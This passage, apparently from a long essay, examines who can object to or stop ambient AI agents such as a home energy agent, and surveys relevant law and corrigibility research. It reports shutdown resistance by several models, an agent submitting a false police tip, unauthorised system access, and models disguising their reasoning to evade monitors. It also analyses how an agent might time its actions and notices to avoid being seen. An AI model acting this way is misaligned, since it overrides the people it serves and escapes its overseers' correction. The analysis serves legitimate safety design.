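The most direct test is to ask people who didn't override. In the example, 5% of silent households would report an unwelcome change under the more comfortable programme and 16% under the less noticeable one. If everyone answered honestly, a survey of about 130 silent households from each programme would detect the difference four times out of five. Tomat and colleagues describe a winter experiment that changed temperatures by no more than 2 °C, yet occupants' feedback showed that few accepted it.

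A utility could also make the change more visible to a random half of its customers, with a clear message and a cancel button. If 75% of dissatisfied households in both programmes then noticed and overrode the change, overrides would rise from 50 to 75 in the more comfortable programme and from 50 to 150 in the other. A large rise would mean that the override rate had been low because people hadn't noticed the change.

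Thermostat records could provide further evidence of whether the model improves comfort. If it does, rooms should spend less time above the temperatures their occupants normally choose, especially when somebody is at home, and people should make fewer adjustments just before and after events. If overrides fall but customers start cooling their homes the evening before, they are still objecting in a different way.

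## Who is able to object

A thermostat may serve five people, only one of whom holds the account. The notices, off-switch and undo button are all on that person's phone. The others can turn the dial if they are in the house and the dial isn't locked. Whether their objections have any further effect depends on their standing, meaning whether the system or its operator recognises them as people whose objections count.

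| Person | How the energy agent may affect them | What they can do | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | Hot rooms from 16:00 | Turn the dial | The agent answers only to the account holder |
| Tenant | Hot rooms, and perhaps the electricity bill | Turn the dial, call the landlord | The landlord chose the system and holds the login |
| Guest | A hot bedroom | Ask the host | They don't know an agent exists |
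| Cleaner or carer | Physical work at 27 °C | Ask the employer | Complaining may cost them the job |
| Neighbour | Noise at 05:00, if the agent cools the house before a hot day | Ring the doorbell | They can't tell that software chose the hour |
| Technician | An unwanted booking, then a cancellation | Answer the email | The agent may be the only reader |

Perez separates the authority to stop a system from whose knowledge counts in deciding to stop it. This distinction is useful in a house, where a guest has no right to change the account's settings but knows better than an account holder at the office how hot the back bedroom is. The agent can refuse to let the guest change the settings and still treat "it's 31 degrees in here" as a reason to stop.

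### Living with somebody else's system

The person who installs smart home devices tends to keep running them. In *Who's In Control?*, Geeng and Roesner (2019) studied 18 people in shared smart homes, using interviews and short questionnaires about daily use. Whoever had installed the devices played an outsized part in choosing, controlling and fixing them. Parents and children negotiated over how the devices were used. Participants voiced few privacy worries about the people they lived with, but most participants had brought the devices into the home themselves, so the study provides the least evidence about residents who had little control over them.

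Giving everyone in the house an account doesn't guarantee that everyone can object. Zeng and Roesner (2019) built an app for shared homes that could restrict who controlled a device, or from where, and could notify people of one another's actions. The seven households that used it for a month made little use of the restrictions, largely because their members trusted one another. This is reassuring about households that get along, which the study set out to examine, but it can't show what happens in homes where people don't trust each other.

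Nilsson and colleagues showed their focus groups scenes of a man living alone, but participants soon brought up other people. One imagined five-year-olds alone in the house calling out "chocolate and popcorn!" and the system placing the order. Another said the system should know who would end up paying. The researchers concluded that an autonomous system has to respect the different rights people have in a particular home.

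Payment is a sensible test of who can object to an AI's decisions about groceries, but a poor one for temperature, because the person most harmed by the heat may be a child or grandparent who pays for nothing. The test also favours landlords. One participant pointed out that people in social housing may get solar panels on the roof without being asked, or lose their electricity without much notice, while people who own their homes are in control. An energy agent chosen by the landlord would be another decision made without the tenant.

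Korus-Du and colleagues identify a tension between personalising heating and negotiating it with the people who share the rooms. Even a system that knows everyone's favourite temperature has to pick one for the living room. If one resident wants 22 °C and another 27, the average of 24.5 may suit neither. Following the latest override favours whoever sits nearest the thermostat, and following the account holder favours whoever installed the system. Each of these rules decides whose objection counts, even if the developer considered it a technical default.

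### When the account holder is the one causing harm

Some people use home devices to control or frighten a partner. Nellie Bowles's *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* (New York Times, 2018) draws on more than 30 interviews with victims of domestic abuse, lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. One woman turned on her air conditioner, and it then switched off without her touching it. Another said the code for her front door changed every day. Typically one partner, usually a man, had installed the devices and knew how they worked. Interviews like these show how the abuse happens but don't measure how common it is.

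An ambient system makes such abuse easier to deny. If the house reaches 27 °C every afternoon, the account holder can blame the agent, and the partner has no log to check. The thermostat should therefore show everyone who lives in the house whether a schedule, the agent or a person using the app made the last change.

A log can also expose the person who objects. Bowles reports a warning from advocates that an abuser who sees that a device has stopped working may become more violent. If the log records who made each change, the abuser can find out who pressed the button on the wall. One compromise is to record that somebody pressed it, but not who. This gives no protection in a home with two people, because the account holder can work out who it was.

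The account holder can also cancel the objection remotely. If a partner pauses the agent at 16:40 and the account holder restarts it from an office at 16:45, the pause lasts only five minutes. Requiring restarts to be made at the thermostat would prevent this when the account holder has moved out but kept the login. It would not stop an abuser who still lives there. In that case the victim needs help from outside the home, which better software cannot replace.

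### A stop that anyone can use

The escalator button has the most generous rule of standing, since anyone present may press it, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Perez notes that two of the people who passed the trapped man near Boston in February 2026 pulled at him briefly and moved on. They were willing to help and needed no permission to press the button, but they didn't press it. People who are allowed to press a button may still not notice it or think of it.

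Restricting who can stop a system adds an obstacle that a bystander can't overcome by thinking quickly. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent controls a connected oven and lets it overheat. The only person in the kitchen is a child, who can see the smoke but has no account and doesn't understand the system. The parent who has the login can't see the smoke. The scenario is hypothetical, but it requires only an oven that takes commands from an app and has no switch within reach.

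The agent may not notice the danger either. Perez cites a 2025 benchmark in which models acted as household assistants and received instructions that were unsafe in the situation. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recognised the danger in 13.4% of cases. Current models are far more capable and probably do better, but a kitchen still needs a switch that works even when the model misses the problem.

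Letting anyone stop a system also has drawbacks, because people may press the button for fun and nobody can tell afterwards who did it. London's railway byelaws discourage this with a fine for using an emergency system "without reasonable cause". An agent can also make the mistake of obeying anyone who sounds like its owner. The agent that shut itself down for a stranger had inferred ownership mainly from a display name and the tone of the conversation.

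In that case, the deleted files and surrendered administrator rights did more damage than the shutdown itself. If the software around the model had let anyone pause the agent but required a login for everything else, the stranger could only have paused it. Much of the apparent conflict between open and secure controls comes from granting the power to stop a system and the power to command it together.

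The rest of the conflict is a matter of costs. Opening the stop to everyone is worthwhile if

useful extra stops × harm each prevents > needless extra stops × cost of each

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open button leads to ten needless stops of the energy agent in a summer, each losing 60 cents in savings. The button then costs $6 a summer, which is probably justified if it spares one guest a miserable afternoon. Suppose also that a child playing with the oven's button ruins a $10 dinner every week, or $520 a year. If a fire would do $50,000 of damage, the button pays for itself by preventing one fire every 96 years. The financial case is closer than one might expect, but it leaves out injury and death, which would usually decide the matter. A cover that a child must lift would strengthen the case for the button, because it would deter play more than it would delay somebody who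 sees smoke.

A burglar alarm should require a code to stop it, because the person most eager to stop it without one is the burglar, and one needless stop may mean losing everything the alarm was protecting. It also matters how many people can reach the control. Only the few people who can get into the house can press a button on the wall, but a stop control open to anyone on the internet would let one stranger pause every household's agent at once.

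### Easy to stop, harder to restart

Industries with dangerous equipment often divide the power to stop it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and to give the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. Perez contrasts this with railways, where a passenger can raise the alarm, and the driver and controllers then check it and coordinate the response with other trains.

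The refinery rule has more to do with the danger of an abrupt shutdown than with a person's rank. If a household agent can stop safely, anyone in the house can be allowed to stop it directly. An agent halfway through moving a company's records is more like the refinery. Anyone should be able to call for a stop, but someone who understands the effects of a half-finished transfer should stop the agent.

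Restarting a system needs a different rule from stopping it. Somebody should first find out why it was stopped, which takes more knowledge than noticing that something is wrong. The energy agent could likewise have separate permissions for stopping and restarting.

| Action | Who may take it | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent and return the thermostat to its own schedule | Anyone in the house | A press of the button on the wall |
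| Report a problem | Anyone, including a neighbour | Nothing |
| Restart the agent | Any adult resident | A code entered at the thermostat |
| Change the temperature limits | Any adult resident, with notice to the others | A personal login |
| Delete records or transfer the account | The account holder | A login and a second confirmation |

The pause has no time limit, so the agent can't resume just because the person who objected has gone to bed. Someone could abuse the button by pressing it every day, but daily presses are also a sign that somebody dislikes what the agent is doing.

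An open pause works only if it leaves the device in a safe state. If pausing a smart lock unlocked the door, anyone who could reach the button could get in. A paused lock should stay locked or unlocked, as it was, from the outside and always open by hand from the inside. For some devices, no single response is safe for everyone present. Nilsson and colleagues recorded an argument about a system that refuses to start a car after its driver has been drinking. One participant wanted an off-switch in case somebody was bleeding to death, and another asked what the switch would do at 70 miles per hour.

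Residents must also be able to get the code. If only the landlord or the installer has it, "any adult resident" does not describe who can object. The thermostat could issue a new code to anyone who holds the button for a minute, then display a notice for a week saying it had done so. This would give guests more power than the table is meant to give them, but that seems a smaller problem than locking out a tenant.

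### Reaching the operator from outside

In some of the high-autonomy incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, an agent harmed people who had never used it. Such people may have no button to press, no account and no idea that an agent was involved.

Those affected by an agent can sometimes block it themselves, as Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents did during an intrusion in July 2026. Hugging Face had no operator to complain to until OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own test four days later. A gym member who loses a place on a waitlist has no security team to block the agent.

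For 81 days, the Philadelphia police didn't know that they had something to object to. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, the model filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, saying it might have information on a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

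The spam filter prevented the worst outcome, an investigator spending time on an invented lead or taking it to a grieving family. It also removed the only chance for someone to ask where the tip came from. Even an officer who doubted the tip would have had little to go on. A web server normally records the network address that a request came from. With time and cooperation at every step, that address may lead to a cloud company, which may pass a complaint to its customer, who may then look for the program responsible.

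Outsiders therefore depend on operators searching their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. Anthropic says that the known cases had minimal real-world impact and that it notified each government agency involved. It doesn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both reasons are fair, but neither concerns the people whom the records describe. If the police had said nothing, a victim's relatives would have had no way to find out.

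Such searches can also miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator, and noticed a set the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Few operators would have the resources for a search on that scale, and the organisation affected in January had still gone about seven months without knowing whom to ask.

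#### Identifiers and contact points

AI agents could carry identification showing who runs them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, linked to information that people dealing with it can look up. One reason is that people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system.

In the case of the false tip, the agent runtime could have attached an identifying label to everything the agent sent, with the operator's name, a contact address and a reference number for the action. The police website could have stored the label with the tip. An officer who had doubts could then have written to the address and quoted the number, and the operator could have found the run, stopped it and checked what else it had submitted. The website could also have rejected labelled tips automatically, which would have ended the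 matter on 18 July.

The reference number would also help establish who has standing to object. An operator can't let everyone on the internet halt its agents, and it can't easily verify that a complainant was affected. Only the operator and the recipient of an action would know its number, so quoting it would be reasonable evidence of being affected. The operator could then immediately suspend everything the agent was doing to that recipient while a person looked into the complaint, and let the agent's other work continue.

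Criminals won't use identifiers, or will copy somebody else's, so an identifier needs a digital signature that the recipient can check. The runtime has to attach the identifier, because a model that works around restrictions might leave it off. A household's agent shouldn't reveal the household's address to every website it visits, so the company that provides the agent would have to forward complaints. An identifier is also useless if nobody reads the complaints. As Perez points out, the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure company can each stop only part of an agentic system. The contact address therefore has to reach somebody who can end the program or revoke its credentials, and who is on duty when the agent is running.

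A neighbour woken at 05:00 by an AI-controlled air conditioner has no message with a number to call. A label on the outdoor unit might provide a telephone number, though ringing the doorbell will usually be quicker.

### What the law provides

Very little law deals with stopping AI systems. Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, seven contain a binding stopping requirement. The forty include thirteen American statutes on companion chatbots, which are so alike that he puts them in one row of his chart. Counting them as one instrument would make the figure seven of 28. He left out rules for existing products and activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, and some of those could be used to stop a machine.

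Only three of the seven laws apply to a system in operation: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and a Korean act on "intelligent informatization". The others mostly suspend a service or withdraw permission to use it. A California law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. Perez looked for powers that let public authorities order a halt, duties that make companies carry one out, and requirements to build in the ability to stop, none of which is a right of the person affected.

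#### The EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) requires a high-risk system to let its human overseers interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Under Article 26(5), deployers (the organisations that use such a system) must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

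High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is a list of uses, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The second covers products that need an independent safety assessment, such as some lifts, medical devices and gas appliances, when AI is a safety component of the product or is the product itself. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied both articles to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to the products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

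An ordinary energy agent belongs to neither group, because it adjusts a temperature to save money. An AI component that shuts off a gas boiler when the flame fails might qualify. A utility's system for preventing a grid failure might also qualify, but the utility's staff would then have the stop button. Article 14 would not give one to customers whose thermostats the utility had locked, as Xcel did in Colorado.

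The household isn't a deployer either, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. A landlord or care home that ran the agent as part of its business could be one, but Article 26(5) would still apply only if the system was high-risk. The Act's one general channel for outsiders is Article 85, which lets anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act's rules complain to the national market surveillance authority. A complaint may help against a careless manufacturer, but it won't help before 19:00.

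#### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation gives rights to individuals, including guests and strangers, regardless of who owns the device. Under Article 21, a person can object to the use of their personal data when an organisation relies on its "legitimate interests" or on a public task. The organisation must then stop, unless it has compelling grounds to continue or needs the data for a legal claim. A guest might use this right against a thermostat company that keeps records of their movements, if the records can be linked to them. A successful objection would stop the company from using the data but wouldn't change the temperature.

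Article 22 comes closer to a right to object to an automated action. It protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human reconsider the decision.

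Three hours at 27 °C probably isn't significant enough for most people, but it could be for someone whose illness makes heat dangerous. Cutting off a household's electricity would be a much stronger case. The agent must also have used the person's data to reach the decision, and a change based only on the electricity price may involve no data about the guest.

The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, so a resident who runs the agent privately on their own computer has no duties to a guest under either article. The GDPR still covers a company that processes the data for its own purposes, and a landlord who uses the system to manage a building. They normally have a month to respond to a request, and can take two more months if it is complex.

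## What corrigibility requires when there is no conversation

Notices, dials and off-switches work only if the agent does not interfere with them. Several theorists have tried to specify goals that would give an agent a reason to keep them working, or at least no reason to interfere. Most of their models include a person who sees the agent's proposal and responds to it, but an ambient system often acts without anyone in that role.

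### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled the simplest version of the problem. A robot is considering one action, and U is how good that action would be for a human. The robot wants to do what is best for the human but is unsure of U. It has three options:

- Act at once, which is worth U.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

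A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore gives the better result in both cases, so the robot gains by waiting whenever it is unsure whether U is positive or negative.

Suppose the robot believes that U, the value of its action to the human, is +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 6 = 2. Waiting is worth 8, because the human prevents the bad outcome. The gain of 6 from waiting is the robot's reason to leave its off-switch alone. This gain comes entirely from uncertainty, since a robot that was sure U was +10 would gain nothing by waiting.

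The human's answer must also depend on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human with lightning, which might switch the robot off whether the action was good or bad. If lightning stopped half of all proposals, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act at once. A thermostat program treats a resident like lightning if it restores 27 °C after the resident's override, just as it would after a power cut.

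Human mistakes weaken the reason to wait. In the example, if the human gives the right answer with probability r, waiting is worth 14r − 6, which beats acting at once only if r is above 57%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off-switch. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution, they derive the gain from waiting as

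Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief, and π′ is how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises. The first term is what the human's judgement adds, and the second is what the robot would lose if the same number of corrections came at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

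Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes useless if it has too little confidence and hard to correct if it has too much. They also acknowledge that, in their model, the robot can learn about U only from the human's answer. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and decide for itself. The home energy agent has such sources in its calendar, its thermometer and perhaps a motion sensor.

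### When nobody may be there

The game assumes that the human is present, sees the proposal and answers well. The following variant, which is not in the published game, relaxes the first two assumptions. Let q be the detection probability, which depends mainly on the length of the veto window, and let c be the loss from waiting. If nobody answers, the agent can act or hold.

| What the agent does | Value | If q = 0.5 and c = 0.5 | If q = 0.05 and c = 0.5 |
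|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Waits, then acts on silence | 2 + 6q − c | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Waits, then holds on silence | 8q − c | 3.5 | −0.1 |

The incentive to defer, which was 6 in the original game, is now 6q − c. It shrinks as q falls, and once q is below c/6 the agent does best to act at once. Such an agent still aims to do what is best for the household, but it skips the notice because it expects nobody to read it. The value of c matters even when people are present. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave with showing that the game's main results hold only if human feedback is free.

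#### When silence should mean stop

With these numbers, acting on silence has an expected value 2(1 − q) higher than holding. As in the earlier veto example, q doesn't affect which default is right. Silence should mean stop if acting without an answer has a negative expected value, which happens here if the loss from the bad outcome is more than 40 or the chance of a good outcome is below 75%.

The agent's estimate of that chance may be wrong. Suppose the agent estimates 80% and the true figure is 70%. At a q of 0.5, holding on silence is then 1 better than acting, whereas it would have been 1 worse if the estimate had been right. If the two figures are equally likely to be true, the two rules do equally well on average, and any harm the agent has failed to count makes holding better. An agent whose estimates nobody has tested should therefore hold.

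#### When an agent would prefer not to be seen

An uncertain agent has a reason to raise q. In the example, each increase of ten percentage points in q is worth 0.6, so sending the notice earlier is worthwhile if it loses less than that gain.

Confidence can reverse this. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that its action is good, and expects residents who see the notice to veto a share e of good actions by mistake. Raising q from 0 to 1 then prevents 0.3 of expected harm but loses 9.9e of expected benefit. If e is above about 3%, the agent does better when fewer people see the notice, even though it has no bad goal or instinct for survival. If its 99% estimate is wrong, it will avoid people when they most need to stop it.

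### What private information changes

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In their main example, an assistant has obtained some code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. Neither can tell the other. All four combinations are equally likely.

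| | Code suits version 1.0 | Code suits version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human has to answer from the version number alone. The human does best by answering "no" on 1.0 and "yes" on 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. So in this example, an assistant that wants exactly what the human wants, working with a perfectly rational human, should act without asking half the time.

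This result depends on the mistake doing little harm. If running old code on the new system caused a loss of 5 instead of 1, the best plan would be to discard the old code and ask about the new code, for an average loss of 1.25. Private information gives an agent a reason to act without asking mainly when the agent can see that little will go wrong.

Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the AI knows, or if the AI can pass on everything it has observed. But giving the human only some of the missing information can make the AI ask less often, and adding a single possible message can turn an AI that always asks into one that hardly ever does. If the human ignores what the question itself implies, extra information can make both worse off, which could give the AI a reason to withhold it.

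The energy agent has the electricity price and the planned temperature, and the residents know that somebody in the back bedroom is ill. A phone notice that sets out the whole plan removes one obstacle to deferring, but the results don't show that a slightly more informative light on the thermostat would help. The results all concern a single decision with free and immediate feedback, so a low q is a problem in addition to the one they describe.

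### Making deference outweigh the task

Some designs do not weigh the benefits of asking against the drawbacks. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes five separate utilities, weighted so that the task cannot outweigh the safety terms. The weights below are invented, but they fit Nayebi's conditions.

| Utility | What it scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the human, −1 for acting or shutting down without asking | 7 |
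| Switch access | A penalty for changing the chance that the off-switch works | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Low impact | A penalty for changing what remains achievable on a range of other objectives | 3 |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness, between −1 and +1 | 1 |

This agent loses 14 points if it fails to wait. It can gain at most 13 from truthfulness, low impact and the task combined, so no energy saving is large enough to justify skipping the question. Nayebi proves that in a one-step game, an agent following the best policy always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and pursues the task only within those limits. Unlike the results of Garber and colleagues, this result doesn't depend on what the agent and the human each know, or on how well the human answers.

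Waiting doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and Nayebi shows that an agent can be corrigible and still do harm on average. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi also assumes that the human will stop the agent whenever the evidence favours stopping, and that switching it off isn't harmful on average. The first assumption fails if the resident is asleep, and the second fails if switching off a heating agent leaves the pipes to freeze.

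The design also doesn't cover the case where nobody is there to answer. After the agent waits, the human in the model can only reply "on" or "off". Suppose a designer adds a timer that answers "on" after ten minutes. An agent that sends its notice at 03:00, while everyone is asleep, would still receive full marks for deference. It would also lose nothing on switch access, because the switch still works. A better measure would be the chance that somebody could press the switch in time, which would bring q into the score.

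The switch-access formula has another flaw for this purpose. It penalises improvements in the switch's reliability as well as reductions, so an agent would lose points for repairing a broken switch. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair such faults or at least report them. Penalising only reductions in reliability would fix this.

#### Running for more than one step

Nayebi extends the proof to repeated decisions and to new agents that the original agent starts, which must inherit its utilities. If the agent has learned the utilities imperfectly, the theorem limits the chance that it acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible.

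That limit is of little use for a system that runs all day. The theorem's conditions can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, which means the agent gives the next step less than a ninth of the weight of the present one. The limit also multiplies any learning error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term for each step. For γ below 1/9, the multiplier passes 400 million after ten steps, which take less than an hour for an agent that checks the thermostat every five minutes. The proof therefore gives no assurance that the design would work in a house, though none of this shows that it would fail.

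### Paying the agent as if it had refused

The corrigibility transformation turns almost any goal into a version that accepts correction. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, illustrates it with an agent crossing a grid to reach a target. One square on the direct route may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables such requests.

The first step is to let the agent refuse any request without penalty. It then has no reason to detour to the button, since refusing achieves the same thing without the detour. The second step is to give the agent, for each route, a reward equal to what that route would have been worth if it had refused, whether or not it does refuse, plus a small bonus if it accepts. With invented values and a bonus of 0.1, the options compare as follows.

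| Option | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Button first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Button first, accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |

The agent now takes the direct route and accepts a shutdown if one comes. It also considers only the immediate reward for each choice, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

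Hudson proves that an agent with the transformed goal accepts updates and performs as well as it would with the original. The proof excludes goals that include their own survival as an end in itself, and it assumes that an action has the same results whichever goal motivates it. The agent's predictions also have to be good, because they determine its reward. In Hudson's experiments, the method worked in grid worlds, and a version written into language models' prompts greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid being detected by a monitor and shut down.

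When being refused doesn't reduce an agent's reward, the agent has no reason to give up reward to avoid people, but it may still avoid them when doing so carries no penalty. Hudson points out that the method doesn't discourage this kind of interference, and advises designers to make sure that disrupting a channel always carries at least a small penalty. For example, cooling a house at 03:00 may cost no more than doing it at 21:00, so the transformed agent could choose either. The agent runtime could add a penalty for every change scheduled when nobody can respond.

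Because the reward is calculated as if shutdown were refused, the agent also has no reason to prepare for being stopped. It might not program the thermostat to return to 24 °C at 19:00, since it plans as though it will still be running to send the command. In Hudson's approach, any reason to make shutdown harmless and to keep people informed enough to request it must come from the agent's original goal. The guarantee also covers only requests that arrive through designated channels. If the designer forgot to include the dial among them, the transformation would give the agent no reason to respect it.

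### Does a capable agent have a reason to resist?

These designs are worth their cost only if capable agents would otherwise work against correction, and researchers disagree about that.

#### Thornley's theorem

Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely that anyone else presses it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by David Thorstad, lists the six assumptions behind the main theorem. The agent's preferences don't depend on which other options are available, don't run in circles, and favour a higher chance of a better result. The agent is indifferent when probability shifts between results it likes equally. It plans by working backwards from what it would do later. It doesn't care whether anyone has tampered with the button, apart from the consequences.

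Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome with the button unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. The agent cares only about how likely each outcome is, not about tampering itself, and preventing the press makes its preferred outcome more likely. An agent that prefers the outcome with the button pressed will press it itself.

Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request changes what an agent should believe, because people seldom ask a system to stop unless something is wrong. An agent that respects people's wishes will also care whether it is defying them, which violates the sixth assumption. Thorstad objects to using such theorems to argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but doesn't deny that agents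 may resist shutdown when less is at stake.

This is a good reply for an agent that has received a request. But much of an ambient agent's effect on its correction channels comes before anyone objects, through its timing, how it words notices and whether it mentions that notices have stopped arriving. Thornley's theorem applies to these choices with little change. An agent that stops when told to can still learn to act where people are less likely to notice.

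#### What training covers

Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, and show that in some new situations most of those goals are better served by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because current models carry lessons over to similar situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake either.

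That seems right for explicit requests, since a model's training data will include many examples of one person telling another to stop. It is less clear how a model would generalize from those examples to a notice that nobody answered. Developers could include unanswered notices in training and test what the agent does next.

#### Evidence from experiments

In the most comprehensive experiment that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 found a way to continue between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others. Researchers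 at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, and also by giving a reason for the shutdown.

Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the behaviour. The models are also more than a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The remedy is more informative. In every case somebody saw the problem and rewrote the instructions, but an ambient agent may run for months on instructions that nobody has looked at since the first day.

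#### Agents that don't mind how long they run

Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between futures of different lengths, so that they gain nothing by prolonging their operation. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. In one grid game, an agent can press a button to extend the game from two steps to five and collect more coins, but an agent trained this way presses it only half the time.

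The method has a more basic limitation for ambient systems. The energy agent runs until 19:00 whether or not someone turns the dial at 16:40. Because the two runs are the same length, the training allows the agent to prefer the one in which nobody touches the dial.

#### Override as a cost

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) extends the worry from shutdown to any human override. Clark considers a capable agent whose goal is "settled": it expects overrides neither to teach it anything nor to correct its mistakes. If people override the agent with probability v and each override causes it a loss of L, its expected loss is v × L. The agent therefore benefits from anything that lowers v, almost whatever its goal.

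The off-switch game example shows why the word "settled" matters. A human who is always present stops one action in five, each of which would have done harm. An uncertain agent gains 6 by waiting for the human, because waiting is worth 8 and acting at once is worth 2. An agent that is sure every action is worth 10 expects the same stops to lower its score from 10 to 8.

Giving the agent a benevolent goal doesn't fully solve the problem. Clark argues that a goal of human welfare rules out harming people but not influencing whether they use their veto. Overrides may become rarer because well-informed people trust the agent, or because the agent has reduced what they know or can do, which Clark calls capture. The energy agent would earn trust by choosing temperatures that people like, and would capture their veto by making an unpleasant change while they are asleep.

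Clark also estimates how strongly a welfare goal would discourage capture. A worldwide system might answer to about 20,000 people in laboratories and regulators, out of 8.1 billion whose welfare counts, so manipulating those few would barely reduce total welfare. In a home with five residents and one account holder, the ratio is one in five, so the same reasoning gives much more protection. But timing a notice so that the account holder misses it may hardly affect that person's welfare, in which case the penalty would be small there too.

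Clark accepts that the argument's central claim is nearly true by definition once its conditions are met, that it doesn't predict what an agent will do about the loss, and that researchers dispute how common settled goals are. An agent that is certain of its goal but expects to make mistakes would still value oversight. Simple ambient systems do come close to having settled goals, though. A scheduler that records every override only as lost savings treats people's objections just as Clark describes. It is harmless mainly because it can't plan around those objections, which a more capable planner scored the same way could do.

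Thornley, Thorstad and Clark therefore disagree less about ambient systems than about catastrophe. All three arguments depend on how the agent interprets an objection. An agent that treats objections as information has a reason to obey the ones that reach it. The designer of a system that works unattended also has to make sure objections can reach it.

### Requirements for an ambient agent

**The agent should not lower q**, people's chance of noticing, below what it would have been if the agent had done nothing to affect it. The energy agent shouldn't send its notice to a muted channel, bury it under ten others or word it so that people skip it. It should also report a broken channel. If the phone hasn't confirmed a notice for a week, the thermostat should display a warning and the agent should stop making unattended changes.

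**The system should not choose its timing to avoid people.** This is harder to state as a rule, because there are good reasons to act when nobody is around. Electricity may be cheap at 03:00, and a warm house bothers nobody if it is empty. The timing is a problem when the people who will feel the effect can't respond.

| Situation | Who feels the change | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The house is empty | Nobody, if the rooms recover in time | Go ahead and log it |
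| Residents are at home and awake | People who can respond | Send a notice and open a veto window |
| Residents are asleep in the affected rooms | People who can't respond | Get approval in the evening, or leave the setting alone |
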